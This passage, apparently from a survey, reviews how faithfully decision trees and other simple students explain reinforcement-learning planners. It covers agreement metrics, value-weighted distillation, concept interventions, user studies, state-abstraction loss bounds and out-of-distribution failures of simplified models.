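In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a neural network that keeps a simulated power grid running. The grid has 14 substations and 20 lines. When a line carries too much power, the network can relieve it by changing how equipment connects to the rest of the grid, with 219 such changes to choose from. They recorded the network's choices only in states where at least one line was above 85% of its limit. They used these records to train a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 larger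 trees.

Besides ordinary agreement, they measured top-k agreement, which accepts any of the teacher's k most probable actions:

F_k = (1/|S|) Σ_{s∈S} 1[π̂(s) ∈ Top_k(π\*, s)].

They then let each controller run the grid for 100 new episodes of up to three weeks.

| Controller | Matches first choice | Matches one of top three | Mean reward | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | – | – | 4,530 | 37 |
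| Decision tree | 78.3% | 99.9% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 93.8% | 5,581 | 59 |
| No action | – | – | 1,821 | 3 |

Agreement with the teacher would have been a poor guide to performance here. The tree disagreed with its teacher's first choice in more than a fifth of the test states and still earned 23% more reward. The forest agreed with the teacher much less often than the tree did, but performed equally well.

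Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons for the improvement. The teacher had not finished learning, and it chose at random among actions it rated as promising, so it sometimes took a poor one. The students always choose the same action in the same state. Testing the teacher with its top-rated action every time would show how much of the improvement comes from removing this randomness.

Top-k agreement separates near misses from choices the teacher would hardly consider, but it can be too easy to satisfy. On the airport map, no place has more than two roads to choose from, so every student has a top-two agreement of 100%. Top-three agreement among 219 actions is a stricter test, although the teacher in that case used two actions far more than the others, which makes guessing easier. A ranking also does not show whether the second choice is almost as good as the first or would cause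 a blackout.

Mean reward also did not reveal that the tree briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its limit in one episode it completed. The simulator allows short overloads, but the operator of a real grid would want to know about them. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend separate safety filters and describe the tree as a candidate for use that has no safety certification.

### Putting value into the training objective

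Some planners choose a number instead of an action from a list, so an exact match is unlikely. Researchers can then measure how much of the variation in the teacher's actions the student reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ_i (a_i − â_i)² / Σ_i (a_i − ā)².

Here a_i is the teacher's action in state i, â_i is the student's action, and ā is the teacher's average action. A perfect copy scores 1, and a student that always outputs ā scores 0. Like agreement, R² doesn't measure how much harm the errors do.

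Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, tried to correct this during training. Their planner controls an offshore wind farm in Belgium that has sold a forecast amount of power in advance, and it decides how far production should depart from that amount. The farm pays or receives money for any difference, at a price that depends on whether the grid has too much power or too little and becomes known only after each 15-minute period.

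The student adds up the effects of one price curve and six charts, each showing how two inputs act together. The researchers used expert knowledge to choose effects that the farm could justify to the grid operator. They trained the student to minimise

L = (1/M) Σ_i ω(g_i)(a_i − â_i)²,

where M is the number of recorded actions, g_i is the payment for the period and ω turns it into a positive weight. Some periods lose money whatever the controller does. For this student, the researchers therefore replaced the payment with the extra profit the teacher made over a simple rule based on price thresholds.

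R² stayed at 0.57 with weighting, but costs fell from €0.63 to €0.58 per megawatt of capacity per period. Costs without any control were €3.22, so the weighted student removed 82% of them and the teacher removed 93%. The experiment used real data from the grid and the wind farm, and a simulator to work out prices. The 8% improvement comes from one farm over six months, so its size could well differ elsewhere.

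These weights prioritize states where the teacher gained a lot, whereas VIPER's prioritize states where a wrong action could lose a lot. A large gain may be partly due to luck with the price. Bruninx and colleagues mention that the weights could also come from Q-values, which would bring the method closer to VIPER.

### Changing a concept to test a reason

A student can make the same choices as its teacher for different reasons. Dmitruka and Freivalds compared what their controllers relied on by shuffling each input across states and measuring the effect. The teacher network depended most on how heavily loaded the power lines were, while the student tree depended most on which equipment connected to which part of a substation. An operator who read the tree to find out why the network acted would probably get the wrong reason, even when both chose the same action.

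A more direct test changes one concept, leaves everything else alone, and compares how the planner and its description respond. The effect of concept c on a policy can be written as

E_c(π) = (1/|S|) Σ_{s∈S} 1[π(s_{c→c′}) ≠ π(s)],

where s_{c→c′} is the state s with the value of c changed to c′. In a faithful description, each concept has about the same effect as in the planner. Ideally, both also switch to the same new action in the same states.

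On the airport map, the instruction "village road, then ring road" matches the planner's route on every trip from home. Only a test that changes how often the bridge is up would reveal that the planner's route depends on this, while the instruction is fixed.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to meet the same requirement, that changes to causal factors should alter its behaviour and changes to other factors should not. They cite an earlier test on Breakout, a game where the player breaks bricks with a ball. Saliency maps highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. When researchers mirrored the bricks near the tunnel, the highlighting around it vanished, which refuted that explanation.

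Interventions also have weaknesses. If two inputs carry the same information, changing one may have no effect because the policy can still use the other. Shuffling related inputs can create impossible states, such as a disconnected line that is carrying power. A test also covers only the concepts that somebody thought to change. The Sokoban and rhyme experiments avoided some of these problems by editing the network's activations, which requires access to the network.

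### What a confidence figure refers to

Many explanations come with a probability of being right. These probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, explanations given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The system that explained failed moves in Montezuma's Revenge gave probabilities that were far too low.

A confidence figure may also measure something other than what the reader assumes. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a language model explains one decision of the Ms. Pac-Man tree. The decision ends at a leaf containing 76,141 training states, and the teacher took action 7 in 75,899 of them. The explanation presents this share, 99.7%, as the agent's confidence.

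But 99.7% is the leaf's purity, the share of its training states with the same action. It measures how well that leaf copies the teacher. The purity would be the same if the teacher had given action 7 a probability of only 51% in each of those states, because the training data recorded only the action taken. Reporting the teacher's certainty would require the teacher's own probabilities.

### Preferring, predicting and performing

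None of these measures requires anyone to use the description. Studies with people mostly measure whether they like an explanation, whether it helps them predict the planner, or whether it helps them do a task better.

The results can differ because each measure depends on different information. A driver who believes the false explanation that the bridge road is closed may be satisfied with it and will predict today's route correctly, but will predict the wrong route once the bridge is up less often. People can do a task well by following a flowchart without knowing why its advice is good.

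In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared how much people liked explanations of an agent's decisions with how well they could identify the agent's goal from them. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

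| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Chart and description of the rewards it expects | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People's accuracy did not correlate with how easy they found the task or how well they thought they understood an explanation. They were often overconfident. More confident answers were more often right with the videos, but more often wrong with descriptions of the next action. Saliency maps misled people in a consistent way, since the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

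People can answer correctly without understanding the agent's strategy. Those who saw the chart of expected rewards identified the agent that was trying to lose a life about half the time, and did little better than chance on the others. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so they could recognise it from a minus sign.

Ratings and performance sometimes improve together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that people answered questions about a team of agents more accurately with its explanations than with a simpler baseline, and rated its explanations more highly. These explanations described how the agents depended on one another, which people needed to know to answer the questions and which the baseline omitted.

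### The ReShap study

Qian and colleagues tested their Ms. Pac-Man tree on 50 people. Each participant received the tree and four game states, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded the answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 5. They present the results only as charts, without averages or statistical tests, and conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust.

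The design supports little of that conclusion. Everyone used the same tree, so it can't be compared with another explanation. The tree's questions are about numbered outputs of a neural network, such as whether feature 13 is above 0.81, and these outputs have no stated meaning in the game. A person can answer correctly by comparing numbers without learning anything about how the agent plays. People predicted the tree's action, not the teacher's, so the study tests simulatability only for the tree.

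The four published questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree begins with a question about feature 13, so participants may have used a different version of the tree.

### Explanations that people can question

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people choose what they see of an agent driving a car on a simulated motorway. Users pick conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4", and the program finds matching clips in its recordings. A first study with 40 people who had no training in logic showed that people could use the menus. About 90% of answers were correct on four of six questions that involved matching queries to clips or descriptions.

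The second study tested whether the clips help people find a fault. The researchers programmed a car to drive normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then to try to crash. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of the fault and suggested what triggered it. Eight then investigated with ASQ-IT, while the other five could only watch clips that an existing program, HIGHLIGHTS, had selected as important. A partly correct trigger scored 1 point, the exact trigger among several guesses scored 2, and the exact trigger alone scored 3.

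| System | Participants | Average score before | Average score after | Exact trigger in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 8 | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |

ASQ-IT users were more satisfied and felt more in control, but the evidence that they performed better is much weaker. Four of eight answers were correct in the ASQ-IT group and one of five in the HIGHLIGHTS group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56 in a Fisher exact test). The HIGHLIGHTS group also began with better guesses, and its scores fell partly because the final answer allowed only one guess and so could not score 2.

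The interviews suggest that asking questions might help because ASQ-IT users could look for cases that would disprove their idea, such as a car above another in a different lane. HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for such a case to appear, and three of the five gave up the correct trigger for a vaguer one. However, a researcher sat with every participant and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have affected how both groups worked.

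An interactive system also depends on people knowing what to ask. In a pilot study for *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), lay users struggled to think of questions about a plan and asked only a narrow range, so the system suggests questions. Another option is to show users informative examples. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people were better at detecting whether an update had improved an agent when they saw situations chosen to highlight differences between the old and new policies.

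### Which measure suits which purpose

The right measure depends on what people will use the description for.

| Purpose | Main measure | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the planner | Return over complete episodes | The worst moments in each episode, and regret by state to locate the losses |
| Predicting the planner's actions | Action agreement in the situations where people will need predictions | The score from always guessing the most common action, and people's own predictions |
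| Explaining why the planner chose an action | Effects of changing the concepts the explanation names | Whether the description gives the planner's action in that state |
| Helping people do a task | Their results with and without the description | Whether both groups had the same incentives and practice |
| Finding faults | How often people identify faults that researchers planted | How often they report faults that are not there |

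Top-k agreement is most useful alongside ordinary agreement, because it shows whether the disagreements are near misses. Ratings of preference and trust can help predict whether people will use an explanation, but high ratings are a warning sign if the explanation fails the test for its purpose.

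## What is lost in compression, and when does it matter?

Some differences between a planner and its description come from poor training, and more data or a larger tree would remove them. Others remain no matter how good the training is, because the description's vocabulary can't distinguish between two states that need different actions.

### States that look the same

Suppose the route planner receives live traffic reports, and accidents block the ring road on 5% of days. On those days the ring road takes 90 minutes instead of 15, so the planner chooses the route through the town centre, which takes 30. A student whose vocabulary has no test for traffic has to recommend the same road at the village every day.

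| Ring road | Share of days | Regret of taking the ring road | Regret of taking the town centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 0 | 15 |
| Blocked | 5% | 60 | 0 |

Always taking the ring road loses an average of 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes per trip, all of it from one day in 20. Always taking the town centre loses an average of 0.95 × 15 = 14.25 minutes, so the ring road is the better rule.

A rare state can also change which rule is best. If a blocked ring road made the driver miss a flight, and the driver counted that as 300 lost minutes, the ring-road rule would lose 15 minutes per trip on average. The town-centre rule would then be better, even though the planner takes that route on only 5% of days. Clear days are 19 times as common as blocked days, so the best rule changes when the regret on a blocked day passes 285 minutes, which is 19 times the regret on a clear day.

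In general, let z be a group of states that look alike in the vocabulary, and p(s) the share of decisions that the student faces in state s. The lowest average regret that any rule in the vocabulary can achieve is

L_min = Σ_z min_a Σ_{s∈z} p(s) [V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)].

This assumes that the student has no memory and that its choices don't affect how often each state comes up. More training can't reduce L_min, but adding a new concept can. For example, a concept that tests whether the ring road is blocked would save the driver three minutes per trip.

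The chess networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* take the current position as input but not the earlier ones, and a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The same move from the same input can therefore keep a winning position in one game and give away a draw in another. The researchers added a check that sets a move's estimated chance of winning to 50% if it would make a position occur for the third time, but the networks still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

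The training labels also merged some outcomes. Every forced checkmate counted as a 100% chance of winning, so the smallest network once passed up a mate in three moves and started a mate in five. The longer plan would also win if the network finished it, but the network has no record of its own moves and may switch to another plan each turn. The labels assign zero regret to each switch, even though switching sometimes keeps the network from winning.

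### A bound on the loss from merging states

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove limits on how much return a planner can lose by treating similar states as one. In their main case, two states may share a group only if their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. The planner averages the rewards and transitions within each group, finds the best policy for this smaller task, and follows it in the original. From any state s, its loss is at most

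V\*(s) − V^{π_φ}(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

Here φ is the grouping, π_φ is the resulting policy, and γ is the discount factor. The result assumes that γ is below 1 and that every reward lies between 0 and 1. The proof has three steps:

1. Averaging within groups changes the Q-values by up to ε at each step, which adds up to at most ε/(1 − γ) over the future.
2. The policy can prefer a worse action only if the errors in two Q-values outweigh the difference between them. The regret of its choice is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
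3. Losing that much at every step, with discounting, gives the bound.

The bound is useful only for very similar states. No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.95, the highest possible return is 20, and ε has to be below 0.025 for the bound to guarantee anything. A designer who doesn't know the Q-values can group states by their rewards and transitions instead, but the bound for that method also grows with the number of states. With 100 states and the same γ, ε would have to be below about 0.000013.

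Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues tested a task with 626 states in which a taxi delivers passengers. With ε between 0.02 and 0.025, merging reduced the number of states without lowering the return, although the bound allowed a loss of at least 16 out of 20. With a slightly larger ε, the return fell sharply because merging removed information the taxi needed to complete its task, and the taxi earns nothing unless it does. In randomly generated tasks, which have many nearly optimal policies, the return declined gradually as ε increased.

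Merging can also be lossless. In a grid with ten rows and four columns, where the reward is at the top, moving up is always best. All four squares in a row have the same Q-values, so the 40 states can be merged into ten. A person needs only the instruction "always go up", but the theorem's condition keeps the ten rows separate because their Q-values differ. Those values matter only to someone who wants to know how much worse a sideways step would be.

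### Trading length against return

Rate-distortion theory, which grew out of Claude Shannon's work on communication in 1948, describes the best possible trade between the length of a message and the harm done by shortening it. The central definition is

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

X is the original information and X̂ is the shortened version. The function d measures the harm, D is the average harm allowed, and I is mutual information, measured in bits. R(D) is the smallest amount of information that keeps the average harm within D.

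In the ring-road example, X is the state of the road, X̂ is the advice, and d is the regret. Advice that never changes contains no information about the road and loses three minutes per trip. To lose nothing, the advice has to change whenever the road is blocked, which takes about 0.29 bits per trip. This is less than one bit because blockages are rare, so an efficient code can use very short messages for long runs of clear days. The curve falls from 0.29 bits at zero loss to zero bits at three minutes, and no description can lose less time with the same number of bits.

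Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, apply the same idea to groups of states. They look for the grouping φ that minimises

|S_φ| + β E[V^{π_E}(s) − V^{π_φ}(φ(s))],

where |S_φ| is the number of groups, π_E is an expert's policy, and π_φ is a policy that sees only the groups. The average is over the states the expert visits. A larger β puts more weight on return and less on having few groups.

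They know of no efficient way to solve this problem, so their algorithm, DIBS, solves a related one. It starts with random groups and moves each state to the group z with the highest value of

log ρ(z) − β D_KL(π_E(·|s) ‖ π_φ(·|z)).

Here ρ(z) is how often the expert is in the group, and D_KL measures how much the expert's action probabilities in state s differ from the group's. The algorithm then recalculates each group's frequency and average action probabilities, and repeats the process until the results barely change.

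One test of DIBS used an 11-by-11 grid divided by walls into four rooms. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. With β = 0, the algorithm usually put all the states in one group, and the resulting policy lost about 0.45 in value compared with the expert. Two groups were enough to do nearly as well as the expert. With β = 1, the policy matched the expert using four groups, which roughly correspond to the four directions of movement. Raising β to 20 produced nine groups but no further gain.

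DIBS measures differences in action probabilities, not regret. A rare state in which one mistake is disastrous has little influence on the groups or on action agreement.

The curve also doesn't show whether people can understand the groups. A city's junctions might be divided into "north of the river" and "south of the river", or into two lists of 2,500 junctions with no visible pattern. If the groups are equally common and the policies earn the same return, both divisions are at the same point on the graph. The four-rooms groups are easy to show as coloured areas on a map, but the objective doesn't require this.

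Average length in bits is also a poor measure of reading effort. A rule for an event that happens once in ten years adds almost nothing to the average message length, but a person has to read and remember it like any other rule. A method that minimizes the number of rules is therefore more likely to drop it than one that minimizes average length in bits.

### What tends to disappear

Compression often loses rare behaviour first. AI-Interpret, for example, discards small clusters of the teacher's choices before it looks for a rule. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model imitated a neural network on California housing data. The linear model's fidelity score, where 1 is a perfect match, fell to 0.289 for the 10% of homes in the lowest-income areas, because the network's behaviour there was too complicated for it to match.

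Records of a planner's behaviour also don't show how it would act in situations it never faced. Blüml and colleagues changed the layout of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man after people and neural networks had learned the original. Both did worse, but the performance of every network they tested fell more than the people's did. A description built from games in the original maze could match a network's behaviour in every recorded state and still not show that the network would do worse in a changed maze.

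A list of a planner's moves leaves out the alternatives it rejected. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* compared small chess networks that learned only Stockfish's best move with others that learned Stockfish's value for every legal move.

| Training target | Puzzles solved | Best move chosen | Rank correlation with Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move only | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 |
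| Value of every legal move | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 |

The last column measures how well the network's ranking of all the legal moves matches Stockfish's, where 1 is a perfect match. The networks that learned only best moves ranked the alternatives much less accurately. Most of the difference is probably due to the amount of data, since each position has one best move but about 30 legal ones. The missing values are also a problem for explanation, because a user who asks "why not this move?" is asking about a rejected branch.

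A student loses its teacher's uncertainty when it always takes the same action in a state where the teacher would sometimes take another. Suppose the teacher is a planner that randomly takes the village road on 70% of trips and the bridge road on 30%. A student that always takes the village road matches 70% of the planner's recorded choices. If the planner chose again, it would match only 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²).

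*Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which copies a language-model agent, therefore divides the student's accuracy by the accuracy the teacher gets when it chooses again. It uses balanced accuracy, which gives each action equal weight. In the road example, the student and the planner would both score 50%, giving a perfect ratio of 1, even though the student wouldn't show that the planner was undecided. The paper's student also outputs a probability for each action, which can preserve that information.

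Compression can also remove fine adjustments. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a decision tree that copies a neural network balancing a pole. The network can apply any amount of force, but each leaf of the tree can apply only one fixed force. The tree's actions stayed close to the network's and the pole stayed up. However, the tree switched rapidly between forces, and the pole rocked between two angles. This is harmless in a simulation but could wear out a real motor.

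A compressed description can predict an agent's actions correctly and still lose the reason for them. For the Pong agent that followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, "It keeps its paddle level with the ball" would have predicted most moves correctly. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide. The difference between the two reasons becomes visible only when the opponent stops following the ball.

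### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified network that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on unfamiliar ones. They first trained small two-layer language models on strings of brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict a closing bracket that came at least ten positions after its opening bracket.

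The original models were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. They were nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention, which finds the most recent bracket that is still open. Attention compares a list of numbers for the current position, called a query, with a list for each earlier position, called a key. The better the match, the more information the model takes from that position. The researchers tried three simplifications and left the rest of the model alone:

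- Keep only the main directions in which the queries and keys vary, using singular value decomposition.
- Sort the queries and keys into clusters, and replace each one with the centre of its cluster.
- Put all the attention on the position with the best match.

Reducing a model's queries and keys to four dimensions produced a simplified version that matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified version often gave a different answer. Clustering produced a similar gap. Anyone who judged the original by these simplified versions would have underestimated how well it generalises.

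Putting all the attention on one position had the opposite effect. This version matched the original on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so it overestimated the original's accuracy there. Matching the original on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore didn't guarantee matching it on another.

Friedman and colleagues examined the errors to see what the simplified versions had lost. An eight-dimensional version failed on some strings 11 or 12 levels deep that the original model handled. The simplified queries and keys seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the original needed for harder strings.

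They repeated the test with larger models trained on Java functions to predict the next character in code. When they simplified one part of the attention at a time, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. There was no such gap for Java code with deeper nesting, possibly because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

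The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one attention component, which seems to copy earlier words, reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

One possible cause is that the researchers chose the main directions and clusters using only familiar inputs. Adding unfamiliar inputs might help, but a feature can be important for generalisation and still account for little of the variation in the activations, in which case a method that keeps the largest variations would discard it. Friedman and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where removing connections harmed performance most on images that people also find hard to classify.

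The study used small models and simplified one component at a time, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for a complete explanation of a large model. It also didn't involve planners, but the danger applies to any description that researchers check only in familiar conditions.

Later results are mixed. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that a fixed explanation of a toy network became steadily less faithful as the inputs changed, and that adapting the explanation to the new inputs nearly eliminated this loss. More encouragingly, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that across 270 models trained on bracket strings, a model's internal structure on familiar data often predicted which rule it would follow on unfamiliar data. This was true even when the structure played no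 part in carrying out the rule, so a useful prediction doesn't prove that the explanation behind it is correct.

### Distilled policies in unfamiliar conditions

Distilled policies can also behave differently from their teachers in new conditions, sometimes better. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined the car-racing programs that Verma and colleagues had distilled from neural networks. Verma and colleagues had found that the programs coped better with new tracks than networks did. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected this was because the programs drove more slowly.

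The new networks trained with a reward that gave half as much weight to speed along the track. The table shows lap times in minutes and seconds, or the average distance the cars covered before crashing. The networks for the first three tracks trained on G-Track-1, and those for the last three trained on Aalborg.

| Track | Distilled program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
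| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | Crashed at 1,608 m | 1:48 |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | Crashed at 1,902 m | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | Crashed at 1,688 m | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | Crashed at 3,232 m | 2:46 |

All the networks trained with the original reward crashed on every new track. Of the 13 cautious networks that learned to complete G-Track-1, 76% finished G-Track-2 and 69% finished E-Road. All four that learned Aalborg finished both of the other tracks. But cautious training was unreliable, because only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete G-Track-1 and only four of 15 learned Aalborg.

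These results weaken the claim that programs generalise better because they are programs. They also show that testing a student can be misleading about its teacher. An engineer who tested only the program on G-Track-2 would conclude that the strategy was safe there, although networks like the one it had imitated crashed.

Neural students can show the same kind of difference. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a group of ten students trained on more varied records of the teacher's behaviour generalised significantly better than the teacher. Collecting the extra records took about 12% as much interaction with the environment as training the teacher. The better performance is useful, but it means the students were no longer accurate models of the teacher in new conditions.

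Both studies compared how well policies performed in new conditions, not how often student and teacher chose the same action. They show that a readable student can diverge from its teacher, but not how quickly their agreement falls as conditions change.

### When leaving things out helps

Defenders of simple explanations reply that such explanations are useful because they leave things out. The city route planner's table of 3.36 million rows omits nothing, but nobody could learn a strategy from it.

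Leaving out information can improve a policy. Rajabpour and colleagues trained networks to control a robot on small grids, then tested them on grids of 100 by 100 squares. Networks that saw the whole grid scored almost zero on all five tasks at the larger size. Networks that received only a few local facts and their own last action scored perfectly on four of the five tasks at both sizes. Seeing the whole grid had apparently given the first networks more irrelevant detail to depend on.

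Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that their power-grid tree succeeded for a similar reason. They trained it only on states with a heavily loaded line, so it didn't use up its limited size on quiet periods when there was little to decide.

Whether an omission is harmless depends first on the regret it causes. "Always go up" can leave out the column because the column never affects the best action. "Take the ring road" leaves out traffic, and following it adds three minutes per trip. A driver might reasonably accept that delay for a simpler rule, but not if a blocked road meant missing a flight.

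It also depends on conditions staying much the same. If blockages became twice as common, the ring-road rule would lose six minutes per trip instead of three. At 20% of days, it would lose 12 minutes, the same as always taking the town centre. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose an explanation and a model have error rates within ε₀ of each other in normal conditions, but the explanation's error is higher by δ in some rare region. Shifting a share

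λ = (Δ + ε₀) / δ

of the probability to that region makes the explanation's error exceed the model's by at least Δ. With ε₀ = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, for example, a shift of 20% is enough for a gap of 0.09.

Whether the loss matters also depends on what the user asks. "Take the ring road" is good advice for a driver on an ordinary day, but it doesn't help someone who asks why the planner went through the town centre yesterday. Briefly stating when the rule applies can prevent much of the harm. For example, "Take the ring road unless it is blocked" adds only four words and removes the loss, provided the driver can find out whether the road is blocked.

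To check these conditions, someone has to run the planner in the states that the explanation leaves out. The explanation and records of ordinary trips are not enough. *Position* (2026) recommends choosing test conditions in which the supposed mechanism should still work but likely shortcuts would fail, such as a game of Pong in which the opponent stands still. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* recommends comparing several explanations instead of relying on one. If two explanations match the planner in familiar states but predict different actions in other states, at least one of them is wrong in those other states, which makes them good states to test first.

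## How much data do the methods need, and do they scale?

Running a planner in extra states takes little effort when the planner and its task are both computer programs. A simulator can produce as many situations as a student needs, and the teacher can label each one almost at once. The inputs that take the most effort are usually those that people have to supply, such as a vocabulary, labelled examples of a concept, or names for the features inside a network.

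### What each method needs

| Method | Access it needs | Data in one study | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree distilled by VIPER | The planner's action in any state, its value estimates and a simulator | 800 episodes of Pong | Choosing the features |
| Decision tree optimised directly | The task's complete transition probabilities, but no planner | Tasks of up to 7,958 states | Choosing the features |
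| Rule found by AI-Interpret | Recorded choices, ratings of the alternatives and a simulator | 64 recorded rounds | A grammar that generated 14,206 tests |
| Reason in the user's concepts | A model of the task that can be run | About 100 sampled states | Ten concepts per game screen, with examples to train a classifier for each |
| Concept vector from AlphaZero | Internal activations and the search tree | About ten examples per vector | 36 to 48 puzzles for each grandmaster |
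| Attribution graph | All internal activations | A replacement model with 30 million features | Grouping and naming features |

These amounts measure different things, so they don't show which method needs the fewest resources. In most rows, though, the bottleneck is the vocabulary. In Human-Interpret, for example, analysing the problem and writing the tests took most of the time, and more recordings don't help when a test is missing.

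Lack of access can also limit these methods, because outsiders can't record the activations of a network that its developer keeps private. Even value estimates are often unavailable. Kohler and colleagues could not use Q-DAgger with some of their teachers, because the teachers had no Q-function or chose from a continuous range of actions.

### How well small students copy large policies

Kohler and colleagues took trained neural networks from a public collection and distilled them into four types of student: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. A question in an oblique tree can combine several features, as in "Is the position plus twice the speed above 3?" Varying the sizes of the trees and networks gave 15 kinds of student. Each student learned from a total of 50,000 or 100,000 recorded steps.

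To compare tasks, the researchers put every student's return on a common scale:

score = (J(student) − J(random)) / (J(teacher) − J(random)).

A student that plays at random scores 0, and one that earns as much as its teacher scores 1. The averages below leave out the top and bottom quarters of the scores. They are approximate because the researchers show them only in charts. Each range covers several imitation methods.

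| Tasks | Number of students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Classic control, such as cart-pole | About 35,000 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Simulated robots | About 5,000 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| Atari games, played from lists of objects | About 400 | 0.08 to 0.20 |

Students came close to their teachers on the simple tasks but were often nearer to random play on the others. DAgger worked best on the robot tasks and Q-DAgger on the Atari games, but students trained with either still fell short of their teachers. The best type of student depended on the task. Neural networks tended to score highest on classic control, and trees on the Atari games.

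The averages combine every type and size of student, so they are a poor guide to how well the best one performs. Ringer and Tokic gave their trees up to 1,024 leaves and got better results on robots. Their tree for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, matched its teacher's score of 355. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the tree scored 5,023 and the teacher 8,898.

Kohler and colleagues also tested their two stand-ins for simulatability, the time a policy takes to compute an action and its size in bytes. Both depend heavily on how a programmer writes the policy. A software library can run thousands of multiplications with one fast command, so large and small policies of the same type measured almost the same. The researchers therefore rewrote every policy as a plain program that does one operation at a time. For a linear policy that drives a car up a hill, the program computes three weighted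 sums of the car's position and speed, one for each action, and picks the action with the largest sum.

After this change, the measurements agreed broadly with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than formulas and networks. The measurements are still rough guides to human effort, because people find it harder to multiply a speed by 30.83 than to compare two numbers, while a processor does both about as easily. Neither measures whether the features mean anything to the reader.

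### Why the students fall short

The gap on harder tasks could come from too little data, a poor training method, or student models that are too small. Kohler and colleagues' averages can't separate these causes, but other studies give some clues.

Ringer and Tokic think their trees for the harder robots probably had too few leaves. This fits their results for simple tasks, where allowing more leaves made no difference. Their tree for Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task, never grew beyond 340 leaves, even when they allowed 2,048. But they did not test the explanation directly by trying larger trees on HalfCheetah.

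A larger student may not help if the training labels are inconsistent. In the power-grid study by Dmitruka and Freivalds, the decision tree had 199 nodes and the random forest had 190,628, yet the tree matched the teacher's first choice more often. The labels came from sampling the teacher's action probabilities three times per state, so the same state could have different labels. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the forest blended these labels, while the small tree predicted the most common ones.

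The training method affects how closely a tree of a given size can match its teacher. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compared two methods on trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions. One trained every question in a full, symmetrical tree at once, so a change near the top could disrupt everything below it. The other added questions step by step, kept the earlier ones fixed, and let some branches grow longer than others. Once the trees had enough questions, the second method came closer to the teacher than the first did with the same number of questions.

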